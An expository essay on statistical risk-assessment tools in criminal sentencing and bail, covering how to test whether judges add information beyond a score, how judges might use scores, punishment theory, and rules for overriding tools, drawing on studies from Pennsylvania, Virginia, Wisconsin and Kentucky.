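Even if nobody can list the facts a tool is missing, a court could test whether its judges respond to some of them. The test described earlier compares pairs of people with similar recorded facts. A newer method, from Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, uses larger groups and has four steps:

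1. Choose a class of models that the organization could realistically use, such as every decision tree that asks at most three questions in a row.
2. Sort past cases into groups within which no model in that class gives much help in predicting the outcome. Formally, for every model *f* in the class, the covariance between *f(X)* and *Y* within the group must lie between −*α* and *α*, where *α* is a small number. (Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together.)
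3. Within each group, check whether the expert's predictions are related to the outcome.
4. Where they are, use them to adjust the forecast, and elsewhere rely on the group's average.

People can be in the same group even if their records differ, as long as none of the chosen models can usefully tell them apart.

Suppose 100 defendants form one such group, and 40 of them reoffend. A judge considers 50 of the 100 dangerous. Of those 50, 25 reoffend, compared with 15 of the other 50. The rates are 50% and 30%, so the judge has detected a difference that the models missed. If the court uses these rates instead of 40% for everyone, the average squared error falls from 0.24 to 0.23. Alur and colleagues prove that the error falls by at least four times the square of the covariance, apart from a small allowance for *α*. The covariance here is 0.05, and four times its square is 0.01, which matches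 the reduction.

A judge who passes this test may have used unrecorded information, or she may have combined the recorded facts in a way that no model in the class allows. In the second case, a more flexible tool could do the same. Using a wider class of models makes the second explanation less likely, but requires more data to sort people into groups that none of those models can divide.

### Doctors and patients with the same bleeding score

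Alur and colleagues tried the method on 3,617 patients who came to three emergency departments with internal bleeding. Doctors admitted 86% of them to hospital, although only about 42% went on to have a serious outcome, defined as urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, death within 30 days, or readmission within 30 days of being sent home. Admitting everyone who scored above 2 on the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, a standard risk score based on nine facts, would have caught 97% of the serious cases, compared with the doctors' 99%, while admitting only 73% of patients.

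Even so, at most score levels, the patients whom doctors admitted were more likely to have a serious outcome than the patients with the same score whom they sent home. This could have been because the score used its nine facts badly. Comparing only patients with identical answers would rule that out, but the 2,893 patients whom the researchers used to build their groups had 669 different combinations of answers, most shared by just a handful of people.

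The researchers therefore used decision trees up to three levels deep to sort patients into seven groups. Among the 724 patients set aside for testing, doctors' decisions were still related to outcomes within groups. However, using those decisions reduced the average squared error only from 0.144 to 0.136, which was not statistically significant.

The groups can also show where an expert's time is most useful. Under one simulated rule, doctors decided only for the group in which their judgment added most, and the other 86% of decisions were automatic. Among patients who did not need admission, the share admitted fell from 77% to 54%. But the rule caught only 97.4% of serious cases, and medical guidelines call for at least 99%. A court that used judges this way would also have to decide how many more mistakes of one kind to accept to avoid mistakes of the other.

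### What a court would need to run the test

A court would have to ask judges for a forecast separate from their decision, because a prison sentence can reflect punishment as well as risk. Judges would also need to make the forecast before seeing the score, or the forecast might simply repeat it.

Measuring outcomes is the harder problem. The hospitals could track patients' outcomes whether or not doctors admitted them. They recorded readmissions among those sent home, and a specialist usually decided whether admitted patients needed urgent treatment. Because of selective labels, a court could run the test only on released defendants, so the result would not show how well judges assess the people they detain. A fuller test would need something like the bail studies' comparison of strict and lenient judges.

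A judge's decision can also change the outcome she is trying to predict, as stricter supervision may have done in Georgia. Admitting a patient to the hospital, by contrast, does not change how badly he was bleeding when he arrived. Alur and colleagues say their method does not extend to settings where predictions influence outcomes. Separate forecasts would help only if the court also compared defendants who received similar sentences or conditions.

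Finally, the court would need many cases. In the example of 100 defendants, the gap between 50% and 30% is just large enough to be statistically significant. If the court tested seven groups and applied a standard correction for testing several at once, it would need about 170 people in a group for the same gap to be significant. Testing each judge separately would multiply the number of cases needed. Pooling all the judges would require fewer cases, but the mistakes of most judges could hide the good judgments of a few.

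### When to prefer facts chosen for the case

A tool collects the same facts about everyone, while a judge can ask about whatever seems important in a particular case. Iakovlev and Liang (2024), in *The Value of Context*, use a mathematical model to work out when that flexibility is worth more than a longer list of standard facts. Their examples come from medicine and hiring. For instance, an employer might view an applicant's arrests differently after learning that he is an environmental activist.

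In the model, many yes-or-no facts about a person together determine the outcome. The human evaluator and the algorithm both know a few standard facts. The algorithm also receives a large, fixed share of the others. The human learns a smaller share, but these can be whichever facts most help the person being evaluated. The "value of context" is how much better that person does when the facts are chosen this way than when the evaluator knows only the standard facts.

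The main result is that the expected value of context shrinks towards zero as the number of facts grows. Suppose there are 40 non-standard facts and the human can learn any four. She has about 100,000 ways to choose up to four facts. But whichever four she learns, the other 36 can still combine in about 69 billion ways, and her estimate is an average over all of them. Averages over so many possibilities are nearly identical, so even the best choice of four facts barely moves her estimate. This result depends on several assumptions:

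- The person being evaluated does not know which of the non-standard facts matter, or whether they would count for or against him.
- A longer list of facts makes the relationship with the outcome more complicated, but does not make the outcome more predictable overall. (The result can survive if this assumption is relaxed.)
- Both evaluators draw the correct conclusion from whatever they learn.
- The algorithm receives a larger share of the facts than the human does.

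Under these assumptions and a further condition on how strongly the person's payoff function curves, someone who wants an accurate evaluation should choose the algorithm once there are enough facts. Iakovlev and Liang calculate, for example, that 14 facts are enough if the algorithm receives 90% of the facts and the human 10%.

A defendant may also prefer the human because she knows less about him, which keeps her estimate of his risk closer to the average. In the model, this benefits him if his sentence depends on that estimate and he would rather have a predictable sentence than gamble on a very short or very long one. A court that wants accurate forecasts would not share his preference.

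The result can fail when people already know what a fact means. Iakovlev and Liang give the example of a patient who lived near Chernobyl during the nuclear disaster and knows this raises his risk of thyroid disease. Telling his doctor this is valuable even if there are thousands of other facts about him. A broken-leg fact is similar, since everyone knows what a hip cast prevents. The result can also fail if only a few facts matter and the person can explain all of them in one conversation.

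The model makes a better case for a richer tool than for the tools courts have now. It assumes the tool has more facts than the judge, but the PSA uses nine factors, and a sentencing judge with a full presentence report may well have more. On the other hand, the model also assumes that both evaluators interpret facts correctly, which gives judges too much credit. In the mid-Atlantic city, many bail judges had extra information and made worse decisions with it.

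### Privacy, manipulation, errors and proxies

Giving a tool more kinds of information can do harm even if it improves the forecast. The messages that Nath and colleagues studied were part of a therapy programme. If residents knew that a computer was using their words to estimate their risk, they might stop admitting to problems or correcting their friends. That could make the therapy less effective and the messages less informative.

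People can also change what they report to lower their scores. A man cannot remove an old conviction, but he can enrol in a class, ask a relative to write a letter or learn which phrases sound sincere. If enrolling in a class predicts success because motivated people choose to do it, it will predict less once everyone enrols to lower their scores. A judge faces the same problem when a defendant chooses what to tell her, although she can ask a follow-up question. In Iakovlev and Liang's model, letting the person choose what to disclose does not restore the value of context, as long as the evaluator takes his motives into account.

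A longer list of facts is more likely to contain an error. If each recorded fact has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, about 9% of defendants will have at least one error among nine facts. With 100 facts, the figure is 63%. Each error may matter less in a longer list, but the defendant also has more to check. He can tell a court that an arrest on his record belongs to someone else, but he has no practical way to dispute one of the 768 numbers that a language model produces from his messages.

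New inputs can also bring in race and poverty indirectly. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that risk assessment instruments do not use race, but that ZIP code and even age can be correlated with it. In American criminal data, Black defendants tend to be younger than white ones. Written records contain many more such clues, including street names, schools and ways of speaking, and developers may not know which of them a language model is using. Other inputs may measure poverty more than conduct. A record of missed appointments, for instance, will count against people who have no car or cannot take time off work.

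Developers can measure what an input contributes by comparing the tool's accuracy with and without it. In Virginia, adding race and the other facts and using a more advanced method together barely raised the AUC, a very small benefit to weigh against the objections to sentencing people partly by race.

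## What a judge should do with a score before fixing the sentence

A sentencing judge usually receives a score as one item in a longer file. Wisconsin's cautions after *Loomis* cover what a score cannot show, but not what she should do next. She can take five steps: check the facts the score is based on, find out what it leaves out, decide when to look at it, keep it separate from her view of how blameworthy the defendant is, and consider how each possible sentence would affect his risk of reoffending. The reasons for these steps are stronger than the direct evidence for them, much of which comes from interviews, surveys and an experiment with law students.

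### Step 1: check the inputs with the defence

Errors in the record are the easiest fault to correct, and the defendant may be the only person in the courtroom who knows about them. The law review article *Young and Dangerous* quotes the legal scholar Melissa Hamilton, who warns that risk tools amplify the effect of a criminal record and may accept questionable sources as evidence of past offending. A false entry can therefore hurt a defendant twice, when the judge reads the record and again through the score.

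To check a score, the defence needs the recorded answers, the source of each answer, and some idea of how much each one contributed. Stevenson and Slobogin (2018), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments and the Double-Edged Sword of Youth*, propose that every score come with the three factors that influenced it most. If a tool has a dozen inputs or fewer, the report could list the points for each. A lawyer with little time could then focus on disputing an entry that added nine points rather than one that added a single point. Judges would benefit too. In a survey of Virginia judges that Stevenson and Slobogin cite, only 29% were "very familiar" with the state's tool, and 22% were unfamiliar or only slightly familiar with it.

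The court should send the same list to the prosecutor as well as the defence, because a defence lawyer has no reason to point out a missing conviction. The check also has to happen early. In places like Virginia, where lawyers see the score while they negotiate a guilty plea, a mistake found at the sentencing hearing may already have shaped the agreement.

### Step 2: ask what the tool does not record

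A judge can know facts that the tool leaves out only if somebody gives them to her. Pennsylvania based a sentencing tool on this idea, separate from the one its parole board uses.

In 2010, the state legislature ordered the Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing to develop a risk tool to help judges find people suited to alternatives to prison. *Ghosting the Machine* (Pruss, 2023) reports that the commission received more than 100 public statements about the tool between 2017 and 2019, most of them strongly negative. Some critics called it racist, and probation officers expected more work without more money. The commission's staff told Pruss that the law required them to produce a tool, so they removed its most controversial parts one by one.

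An earlier version showed the judge a defendant's score and where it fell among other people's scores. The final version, which courts began using in July 2020, still adds up points for facts such as age, sex and prior convictions, but it does not show the judge the total. Instead, a box on the sentencing form reads "Additional Information" if the defendant is in the low or high band, and "NA" if he is in the middle band. "Additional Information" is a recommendation that the judge get more information, typically by ordering a presentence report.

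The commission also switched the predicted outcome from rearrest to reconviction, because critics had argued that arrests partly reflect racial profiling. After an outside audit, it raised the cutoff for the high band and dropped a separate scale for violent crime. It rejected the auditors' advice to remove sex as a factor and to abolish the high band, which they thought was too inaccurate.

Pruss approached 86 judges and interviewed 15 of them, in five counties. Nearly all of the 15 ignored the tool. Two said they consulted it regularly, but neither could recall a case where it had affected the decision to order a report. Judges interested in risk tools were probably more willing to talk, so this small sample is more likely to overstate use than understate it. The commission's own figures also showed no change in how often judges ordered reports.

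Some judges did not know the tool existed or where to find its recommendation. One phoned a supervising judge during the interview to check whether their county used it. The commission had planned six months of training, but the pandemic disrupted it. Others knew about the tool but saw no use for it. They already had their own habits, such as ordering a report after every trial or almost never ordering one. Nearly half thought the reports themselves were unhelpful, because in many counties a judge can learn the same things by talking to the defendant.

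About half the judges also complained that the tool didn't account for a defendant's humanity, and one told Pruss that judges are not robots. But distrust of statistics does not explain the result, because most of the judges wanted more data and four were enthusiastic about other risk tools. Some of them preferred the more detailed assessment that their probation departments already put in the reports.

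Pruss concludes that such tools use scarce resources without changing sentences, and she sees this as a reason to abolish them. For step 2, the interviews support a narrower conclusion. The label called for more information without specifying what was missing, and that information was to come from a standard report that many judges already found unhelpful. A better request specifies a fact that could change the sentence, such as whether an employer has kept the defendant's job open or whether a treatment programme has a place for him.

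Gathering more information can also harm the defendant. A presentence report in Pennsylvania can take 60 days or longer, and one judge refused to keep people in jail for another eight weeks just because of a computer program. Suppose a defendant would wait 60 days in jail for a report that has a one in ten chance of shortening his time there by 180 days. On average, the report would save him 18 days and add 60, unless he would have spent those 60 days in jail anyway. If phoning his employer added only one day to the wait, the call would be worth making even with a one in a hundred chance of the same reduction, because it would save him 1.8 days on average.

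More information can also make a forecast worse, as it seems to have done for many bail judges. The judge can limit this risk by asking for facts that someone can check. Unless a fact is both rare and decisive, she should use it mainly to choose the kind of sentence, not to change the forecast.

### Step 3: decide when to look at the score

The judge can take the first two steps without knowing the score, because the lawyers need only the inputs and she needs only a list of what the tool records. So she can choose whether to form her own view before an officer shows her the score.

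One reason to wait is anchoring, people's tendency to stay close to a figure they have already seen. Starr (2013), in *Evidence-Based Sentencing and the Scientific Rationalization of Discrimination*, suggests that a score might influence even a judge who does not trust it in this way. Starr tested how scores influenced 83 law students, who recommended sentences for two fictional men. Each man had stolen jewelry worth $100,000 and had one minor conviction for underage drinking.

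Robert was a married, middle-aged executive who took jewels from his employer's stores over time and replaced them with fakes. William was 21, unemployed and alcoholic, and he stole from an open display case on impulse. All the students read these facts, and half also read that a risk tool rated Robert "low risk" and William "moderate-to-high risk".

| Longer sentence for | Students without scores (43) | Students with scores (40) |
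|---|---|---|
| Robert | 17 (40%) | 8 (20%) |
| Neither | 13 (30%) | 9 (23%) |
| William | 13 (30%) | 23 (58%) |

With the scores, William's average sentence was about 0.8 years longer and Robert's about 0.9 years shorter. These are large changes, since the average sentence was about five years.

Starr thinks the scores made some students care more about reoffending and less about what each man deserved. But the students may have cared about reoffending all along and learned from the scores that William's problems predicted it better than they had thought. A judge should welcome better information about risk but guard against letting a score reduce the weight given to what the defendant deserves. The experiment cannot separate these two effects. Starr also warns that law students may be easier to influence than judges, and that a real case is much longer than a four-paragraph story.

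Students who read William's case first gave both men longer sentences, but the order did not change the effect of the scores. Starr did not vary whether students saw the scores before or after reaching a view, so her experiment doesn't show that judges would do better to reach their own view first.

Evidence from outside the courts suggests that a judge who writes down a forecast before seeing the score may cling to it, even if the score is more accurate. In one of the laboratory experiments that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review, people rarely changed their predictions after seeing an algorithm's advice. Starr mentions research in which medical and mental health clinicians also resisted statistical tools, though she thinks clinicians may be more confident in their diagnoses than judges are in their forecasts.

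A judge should decide how much punishment the offence deserves before she sees the score, because the score has no bearing on that and might influence her anyway. When she predicts whether the defendant will reoffend, she should usually start from the score and depart from it only for a good, checkable reason, since most people predict less accurately than a decent formula. However, a court that wants to test whether its judges add information to the score needs their forecasts before they see it.

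Even this order cannot keep the score out entirely. If the lawyers used the score to negotiate a plea, the agreed sentence that reaches the judge already reflects it.

### Step 4: keep risk apart from blame

Some facts make a person both more likely to reoffend and less to blame for his crime. Stevenson and Slobogin's main example is youth. Young people tend to be more impulsive and more easily influenced by their friends, which raises their risk of offending but is also a traditional reason to punish them less.

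To find out how much age affects COMPAS scores, Stevenson and Slobogin studied 4,020 defendants in Broward County, Florida, who received a score for violent reoffending in 2013 or 2014. Because the formula is secret, they measured how much of the variation in scores each set of facts could explain. These figures don't measure what accounts for reoffending itself.

| Facts used | Variation in scores explained |
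|---|---|
| Age alone | 57% |
| Current charge and criminal history | About 20% |
| Sex and race | 10% |
| Age and number of prior arrests | 68% |
| All seven factors studied | 72% |

On average, 18-year-olds scored twice as high as 40-year-olds. Some of this gap may come from circumstances common among young people, such as unemployment, which the data did not include. Age mattered less in COMPAS's score for general reoffending, where it alone explained 27% of the variation.

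The US Supreme Court, by contrast, treats youth as a reason for leniency. It has ruled out the death penalty and mandatory life sentences without parole for juvenile offenders, partly because it considers them less culpable than adults. Many states also allow leniency for young adults. Courts vary in practice. Jaejong Wu and Cassia Spohn reviewed about 60 studies of age and sentence length, and 40% found longer sentences for older offenders while 57% found shorter ones.

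Stevenson and Slobogin imagine two men who could easily receive the same COMPAS score for violence. James is 18 and is charged with possessing marijuana. He has a similar charge pending and once missed a court date. Carl is 40 and is charged with aggravated assault. He has earlier convictions for armed robbery and selling cocaine. James's score comes largely from his age, while Carl's comes largely from his violent record.

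A judge can consistently believe that James's age makes him more dangerous and less to blame. But a label such as "high risk of violence" sounds like a description of his character, so it may lead her to treat him as more to blame, which his age gives her no good reason to do. Stevenson and Cox (2026), in *Eugenic Criminology and the Birth of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice*, suggest that acting against people for what they might do may seem more acceptable if they are thought to be inherently bad rather than good people in a bad situation.

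Florida's Supreme Court dealt with a similar confusion over mental illness in *Huckaby v. Florida* (1977). The trial court accepted that a murderer's illness reduced his blame but sentenced him to death, partly because the killing was especially heinous. The Supreme Court reversed the sentence because, as far as the record showed, the illness had caused the heinous manner of the killing and so could not also increase his blame.

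A judge can avoid this mistake by writing two separate findings, one on what the defendant deserves for this offence and the other on his risk and the main factors behind it. In James's case, the second would list his age, the pending charge and the missed court date. If the judge thinks worse of him only because of the word "high", nothing in that list supports that view.

Some judges may already correct for youth without such a procedure, as judges in Virginia partly did. Stevenson and Slobogin's figures on COMPAS do not show that listing the main factors would change judges' decisions.

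The judge also has to combine the two findings, on risk and on blame, into one sentence. Stevenson and Slobogin admit that weighing a young man's extra risk against his reduced blame is difficult and subjective. The same problem arises with mental illness and drug addiction, and perhaps with unemployment. A long criminal record is different because it usually raises both risk and blame. A judge who has already lengthened the sentence for past convictions would be double counting if he lengthened it again for a score that consists mostly of the same convictions.

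### Step 5: ask what the sentence would do to the risk

A score predicts how likely someone is to reoffend, but a judge also needs to know how each sentence she could give would change that likelihood. Starr points out that existing tools are not designed to estimate this. Their developers pool data on people who received all kinds of sentences, and the formula does not include the sentence as a variable.

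Suppose a court could give probation or a year in prison to two groups of 100 people. The table shows how many in each group would reoffend within five years of sentencing, including any time in prison.

| Group | Probation | A year in prison | People kept from reoffending by prison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher score | 60 | 57 | 3 |
| Lower score | 40 | 32 | 8 |

A judge who knows only the scores would choose prison for the first group, although prison would do more good in the second. The numbers are invented, and the real pattern could be the reverse, but she cannot tell which from the score alone.

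Prison affects crime in two main ways. It stops a person from committing crimes outside while he is there, and this benefit should be larger for people at higher risk. It also changes what he does afterwards. He may fear going back, or he may lose his job and make criminal friends. These later effects may last much longer than the sentence, which had a median of 1.7 years for people sent to prison by American state courts in 2006.

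Researchers disagree about the overall effect of incarceration on crime. In 2013 Starr concluded from the better studies, which used random assignment of judges or changes in the law, that longer sentences reduce later offending on average, though each added year helps less. David Roodman concluded in a 2017 review that the best estimate for the effect of additional incarceration on crime in the United States is zero, because harm after release cancels the benefit of keeping people locked up. In Virginia, offenders who scored just above the tool's cutoff were incarcerated more and reoffended less than those just below it, but that result covers only nonviolent offenders with similar scores.

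A judge cannot tell from either general conclusion whether prison works better for people with high scores. A study by Ilyana Kuziemko, which Starr cites, suggests that longer terms deterred older offenders much more than younger ones and slightly increased reoffending among the young. If so, being young may raise a person's score while making a longer sentence less useful.

A score can help a judge decide who should get treatment, even if it doesn't show how long a prison sentence should be. *Does predictive sentencing make sense?* (Castro, Rubel and Schwartz, 2024) cites a study in which high-risk people who completed a programme of cognitive behavioral therapy, which teaches people to notice and change habits of thought, had a 50% lower reoffending rate than similar people who did not take part. People who finish a programme may be more motivated than those who never start, so the true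 effect could be smaller. The paper also cites research suggesting that such programmes can make low-risk people more likely to reoffend.

Over half of the judges Pruss interviewed would have preferred something other than what Pennsylvania's tool gave them, and their suggestions included information on how different sentences affect reoffending. Starr doubts that researchers can supply this information soon, because they would need to follow people for many years and estimate the effects of prison separately for each kind of offender. She also sees a fairness problem, since using a tool to give longer sentences to people who respond well to prison would penalize them for not being incorrigible.

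Until there is better evidence, a judge who adds a year to a man's sentence can at least state whether she is doing it to keep him off the street or to reform him. The benefit of keeping him off the street is fairly certain but ends when the year does. A high score is not evidence that the extra year will reform him.

### Whether risk should affect the length of a sentence

Castro and colleagues argue that a high score never justifies a longer prison sentence. They begin with Paul Zilly, whom Wisconsin convicted in 2013 of stealing a push lawnmower and some tools. His lawyer and the prosecutor had agreed on a year in the county jail followed by supervision. The judge read his COMPAS results, called them "about as bad as it could be", and rejected the agreement. He gave Zilly two years in state prison and three years of supervision. (The later ruling in *Loomis* forbids judges to use a score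 this way.)

Castro and colleagues take the main theories of punishment in turn and ask whether any supports the extra time. Consequentialist theories justify punishment by its good results. Castro and colleagues reply that longer sentences do not produce better results, relying mainly on Roodman's estimate of zero. They also cite research on California's "three strikes" law, which deterred about 31,000 crimes a year at a cost of about $4.6 billion, or roughly $148,000 per crime. By another estimate, spending a similar sum on police would have prevented about a million crimes, at about $4,600 each.

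Retributive theories justify punishment as a response to wrongdoing, so its severity should match the seriousness of the offence. Castro and colleagues give the example of Hanlon, a driver caught speeding who is likely to speed again. His future speeding does not make the drive he already took more dangerous. It does not necessarily make him more to blame for that drive either, because the cause might be a brain injury he does not know about.

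A third group of theories combines the two. On one version, a person who commits a crime loses his right not to be punished proportionately, but the state should still punish him only if doing so achieves some good, such as preventing crime. Castro and colleagues reject this defence of longer sentences largely because they think such sentences do not reduce crime, so their case against mixed theories depends heavily on the evidence about prison.

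That evidence is too weak to support the argument, because an average effect of zero is compatible with large effects in opposite directions. If an extra year in prison prevented ten crimes by one group of offenders and caused ten by another, the average would be zero, but a court that could tell the groups apart would prevent crime by giving the extra year only to the first. Castro and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that people prone to crime tend to care less about distant penalties, so longer sentences deter them less. That does not reduce the benefit of keeping a high-risk person off the street. Still, anyone who wants to lengthen sentences because of scores should have to show that the scores identify the people whose crimes longer sentences would prevent, and Kuziemko's result for young offenders suggests that they may not.

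In *Preventive Justice*, Slobogin (2021) defends limiting retributivism, a theory in which the offence sets a range of deserved sentences and the risk of reoffending determines where in that range a person's sentence falls. He proposes, for example, three to ten years for armed robbery, one to three years for burglary, and up to one year for a typical small drug sale. All but the most serious sentences might be served outside prison. A parole board, not the judge, would choose the sentence within the range, and it would have to release a prisoner at the minimum unless a risk tool showed a high risk of violent crime.

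The range is wide because Slobogin thinks nobody can say exactly what a crime deserves. In his study with Lauren Brinkley-Rubinstein, people suggested anything from no prison time to four years for stealing a pie. For a death caused by escaped pit bulls, their answers ran from one day in prison to the death penalty.

Other retributivists want much narrower limits. Andrew von Hirsch and Andrew Ashworth would allow variations of only about 5–10%, and never to prevent crime. On a two-year sentence, that is five to ten weeks. Slobogin's range for armed robbery would allow seven more years based on risk, which is a lot to base on tools with such modest accuracy.

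Castro and colleagues also argue, without relying on evidence about prison, that legal punishment must respond to a crime the defendant has committed. The time added for a high score responds to a crime he has not committed, so they consider it crime control rather than punishment, even if it prevents crime.

Slobogin's theory suggests a reply. If three years and ten years are both acceptable punishments for an armed robbery, a man who serves five is still being punished for the robbery, and his risk only explains why the state did not release him sooner. This seems right if desert is that imprecise. But if an armed robbery deserves about four years, the fifth year is punishment for what he might do. Either way, Slobogin still needs evidence that the extra time prevents crime, which Castro and colleagues find lacking.

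The two sides agree on more than their conclusions suggest. Slobogin wants to use scores mainly to release people earlier. He cites an estimate from an audit of prisons in three states that about half of prisoners could go free if danger to the community were the only reason to hold them. Castro and colleagues accept using scores to choose treatment and supervision. Both positions could also rule out Zilly's sentence. If stealing a lawnmower belonged in Slobogin's lowest category, the maximum would be one year, whatever the score.

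### Two burglars with one score

Owen, 20, and Frank, 46, each broke into a closed hardware shop and took tools worth $2,000. Each has a score that implies a 55% risk of reoffending. The law where they live allows a sentence of one to three years for burglary, served in prison or in the community. The table shows what the judge learns and decides at each step.

| Step | Owen | Frank |
|---|---|---|
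| 1. Inputs | Correct | One minor conviction appears twice; removing it leaves him in the same band |
| 2. Missing facts | He broke in with an older cousin he lives with; an aunt in another town confirms that he can live with her | He steals to pay for drugs; a residential clinic confirms that it has a place for him |
| 3. Deserved range, before seeing the score | 12 to 15 months, because he is young and followed his cousin's plan | 18 to 24 months, because he planned the burglary alone and has committed others |
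| 4. Main factors in the score | Age and a pending charge | Past convictions and drug use |
| 5. Likely effect of sentence | Prison may do him more harm than good; a move and a therapy programme may help | Treatment may help; prison would stop the burglaries only for a time |
| Sentence | 12 months under supervision, living with his aunt and having no contact with his cousin | 18 months, starting with six months at the clinic and continuing under supervision |

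The sentences differ in length because the two men are not equally to blame, and in form because different measures seem likely to help them. The judge has not changed either forecast, because many defendants have a place in treatment or a relative who has offered them a room, and she has no good way to calculate how much either fact lowers a 55% risk. The score still matters because it suggests both men are at high enough risk to benefit from intensive help. If Owen's risk had been 10%, the therapy programme might have harmed him.

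At step 4 the judge also keeps the reduction she gave Owen for his youth, even though his score is labeled "high." She does not add time to Frank's sentence for his high score, because the score is high mainly due to his earlier burglaries and his range already reflects them.

If the clinic had no place, Frank might go to prison, and the dispute about risk would matter more. Castro and colleagues would not let his score lengthen the sentence, so he would serve 18 months. Under Slobogin's approach, he would also get out after 18 months unless a tool showed a high risk of violence, in which case the state could hold him for up to 24 months. The two approaches could then differ by up to six months, and the judge would need some reason to think that holding Frank longer would make other people safer.

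Owen's sentence raises a different problem. Suppose a third man has the same score, offence and degree of blame as Owen, but no relative with a spare room. If the judge sends him to prison for that reason, the man loses his freedom because his family is poor or absent. Starr argues that the Constitution does not allow courts to imprison people for longer because of poverty, even if poverty predicts reoffending. The court could avoid the problem by finding him a place in a hostel.

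## Rules for overriding a score, and checks on the overrides

The judge who sentenced Owen and Frank didn't change either forecast, but other judges will want to change forecasts in their own cases. A court system can limit when judges override forecasts, check the overrides afterwards, or both. The table compares eight possible rules.

| Rule | Mistakes it reduces | Mistakes it adds | Evidence |
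|---|---|---|---|
| No overrides | False alarms; differences between judges | Misses every true exception | Louisiana's parole rule; simulations for bail and for Virginia |
| Free discretion | Missed exceptions | False alarms; unequal treatment of similar defendants | Fairly strong, from bail and from Virginia |
| Closed list of grounds | Overrides for common or vague reasons | Misses exceptions that nobody thought to list | Indirect |
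| Written reasons | Careless overrides | Misses exceptions that a busy judge doesn't bother to explain | Weak; Kentucky required only a few words |
| Second reviewer | One judge's misjudgments | Delay; rejects some true exceptions | Indirect |
| Cap on the rate | Overrides with the least support | Misses true exceptions once the judge reaches the cap | Indirect |
| Leniency only | Unnecessary detention | Releases dangerous people who have low scores | Indirect |
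| More latitude for judges with a good record | Bad overrides by weaker judges | Unequal treatment; errors in ranking judges | Lasting differences in skill in one city |

"Indirect" means that the argument for the rule comes from research on something else, such as how often people see exceptions that aren't there, rather than from a test of the rule itself.

A closed list of grounds for override fits Grove and Meehl's view of sound exceptions, because a legislature can decide in advance which facts are rare, decisive and checkable. The list might include paralysis, the last stage of a terminal illness and a proven error in the record. But nobody can foresee every rare fact. For example, a sociologist listing reasons to miss the cinema might well have left out a hip cast. A court could add an "other" category and require a second judge to approve any override that uses it.

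The earlier example of 10,000 defendants shows when a reviewer or a cap would help. The judge flagged 650 people as exceptions, but only 160 of them were.

| Rule | Overrides that remain | True exceptions among them | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free discretion | 650 | 160 | 25% |
| Reviewer who examines the evidence afresh | 153 | 128 | 84% |
| Reviewer who approves 90% of requests | 585 | 144 | 25% |
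| Cap of 200, best-supported overrides first | 200 | up to 160 | up to 80% |
| Cap of 200, overrides picked at random | 200 | 49 | 25% |

The reviewer in the second row is as accurate as the judge and makes mistakes independently of her, so the reviewer confirms 80% of the true exceptions and 5% of the false ones. A reviewer who only reads the judge's reasons and usually accepts them adds delay without improving the mix of true and false exceptions. A cap on overrides helps only if the judge can tell which of her overrides have the best support. The cap also stays the same however many true exceptions come before her that year.

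Under a leniency-only rule, the judge in the bail example who swapped ten people could still release the ten whom the tool would detain, but she could no longer detain the ten whom it would release. The court would release 90 people instead of 80, and the average number who reoffend would rise from 18 to 19.5. Many courts might accept 1.5 more reoffenders in return for jailing ten fewer people. But the judge couldn't detain a man with a low score who has threatened to kill his former partner, so the rule would need an exception for specific threats.

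### The case for removing discretion

If most judges make worse predictions when they override a tool, a court could forbid overrides. In *Iudicium ex Machinae*, Thomsen (2020) argues that a more radical step, letting software determine the whole sentence, would be morally permissible in principle.

Thomsen argues that most facts about a case, such as the offender's hair color, have no bearing on the sentence, in reply to the common objection that no program could allow for everything that makes a case unique. A theory of just sentencing determines which facts matter and how, and a programmer can write those rules into the software. If nobody can list every mitigating circumstance in advance, a judge can decide whether one is present and enter the answer. The program then weighs that answer against the other facts, using the same weights for every defendant. People do this badly when there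 are many facts to weigh.

Thomsen would not train the program on past sentences, because he thinks courts punish too harshly and the program would reproduce that. He would have programmers base it on theories of punishment instead. Since those theories conflict, he suggests choosing the sentence that does best on average across them, giving more weight to the theories more likely to be right. Somebody would still have to set the weights, and an armed robber could get three years or ten depending on the weights chosen.

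It can also be hard to show that a tool performs better than judges. Suppose that in 100 cases a tool unnecessarily detains 15 people who would not have reoffended and releases five who do, for 20 mistakes. A judge makes 24 mistakes, detaining six people unnecessarily and releasing 18 who reoffend. The tool is more accurate, but if an unnecessary detention is twice as bad as releasing someone who reoffends, the tool's weighted total is 35 and the judge's is 30. Comparing whole sentences also requires a standard for what each crime deserves. Agreement with judges is a poor standard if judges are sometimes biased, and philosophers have not settled on another.

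This objection is much weaker for bail in the mid-Atlantic city. When a tool and a judge release the same number of people but fewer of those released by the tool reoffend, the tool also detains fewer people unnecessarily. Where the law makes risk the only question and a local tool outperforms nearly every judge, there is a good case for allowing very few overrides.

However, Thomsen acknowledges that if judges lost their discretion, prosecutors could still influence the sentence through their choice of charge, and judges would still supply some of the inputs. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (Esthappan, 2024) cites research in which court officers adjusted the information they entered to get a score closer to their own view. These adjustments are harder to review than overrides, which leave a record, because an adjusted answer looks like any other.

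Thomsen is wary of automated sentencing because of penal populism, the political appeal of promising harsh punishment. A legislature that controlled the program could lengthen every sentence by changing a few numbers, and no judge could soften the result. He concludes that automated sentencing may be desirable in theory but that we ought not to try it.

### Kentucky's recommendations and who takes the blame

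In Kentucky, judges seem to have followed advice partly because it gave them someone else to blame. In 2011, a pretrial officer would phone a judge within 24 hours of a defendant's arrival in jail, describe the case and often report the risk level from a points tool. A score of 14 or more out of 24 counted as high risk, and anything lower counted as low or moderate. That June, a new law recommended that judges not require money bail from low- and moderate-risk defendants. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants and left the scoring unchanged.

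On the points table in McKay's *Who decides?* (2025), missing court for a criminal traffic violation adds one point. A defendant with 13 points got a favorable recommendation but would not have gotten it with one more such missed hearing.

The share of all low- and moderate-risk defendants whom judges released without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 31%. Part of that rise could have come from the prediction, because the law also required judges to consider the risk level. Albright estimates that judges were already doing so in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the remaining cases, Albright attributes a rise of 4.6 to 6.2 points near the cutoff, from a starting rate of 16%, to the recommendation alone.

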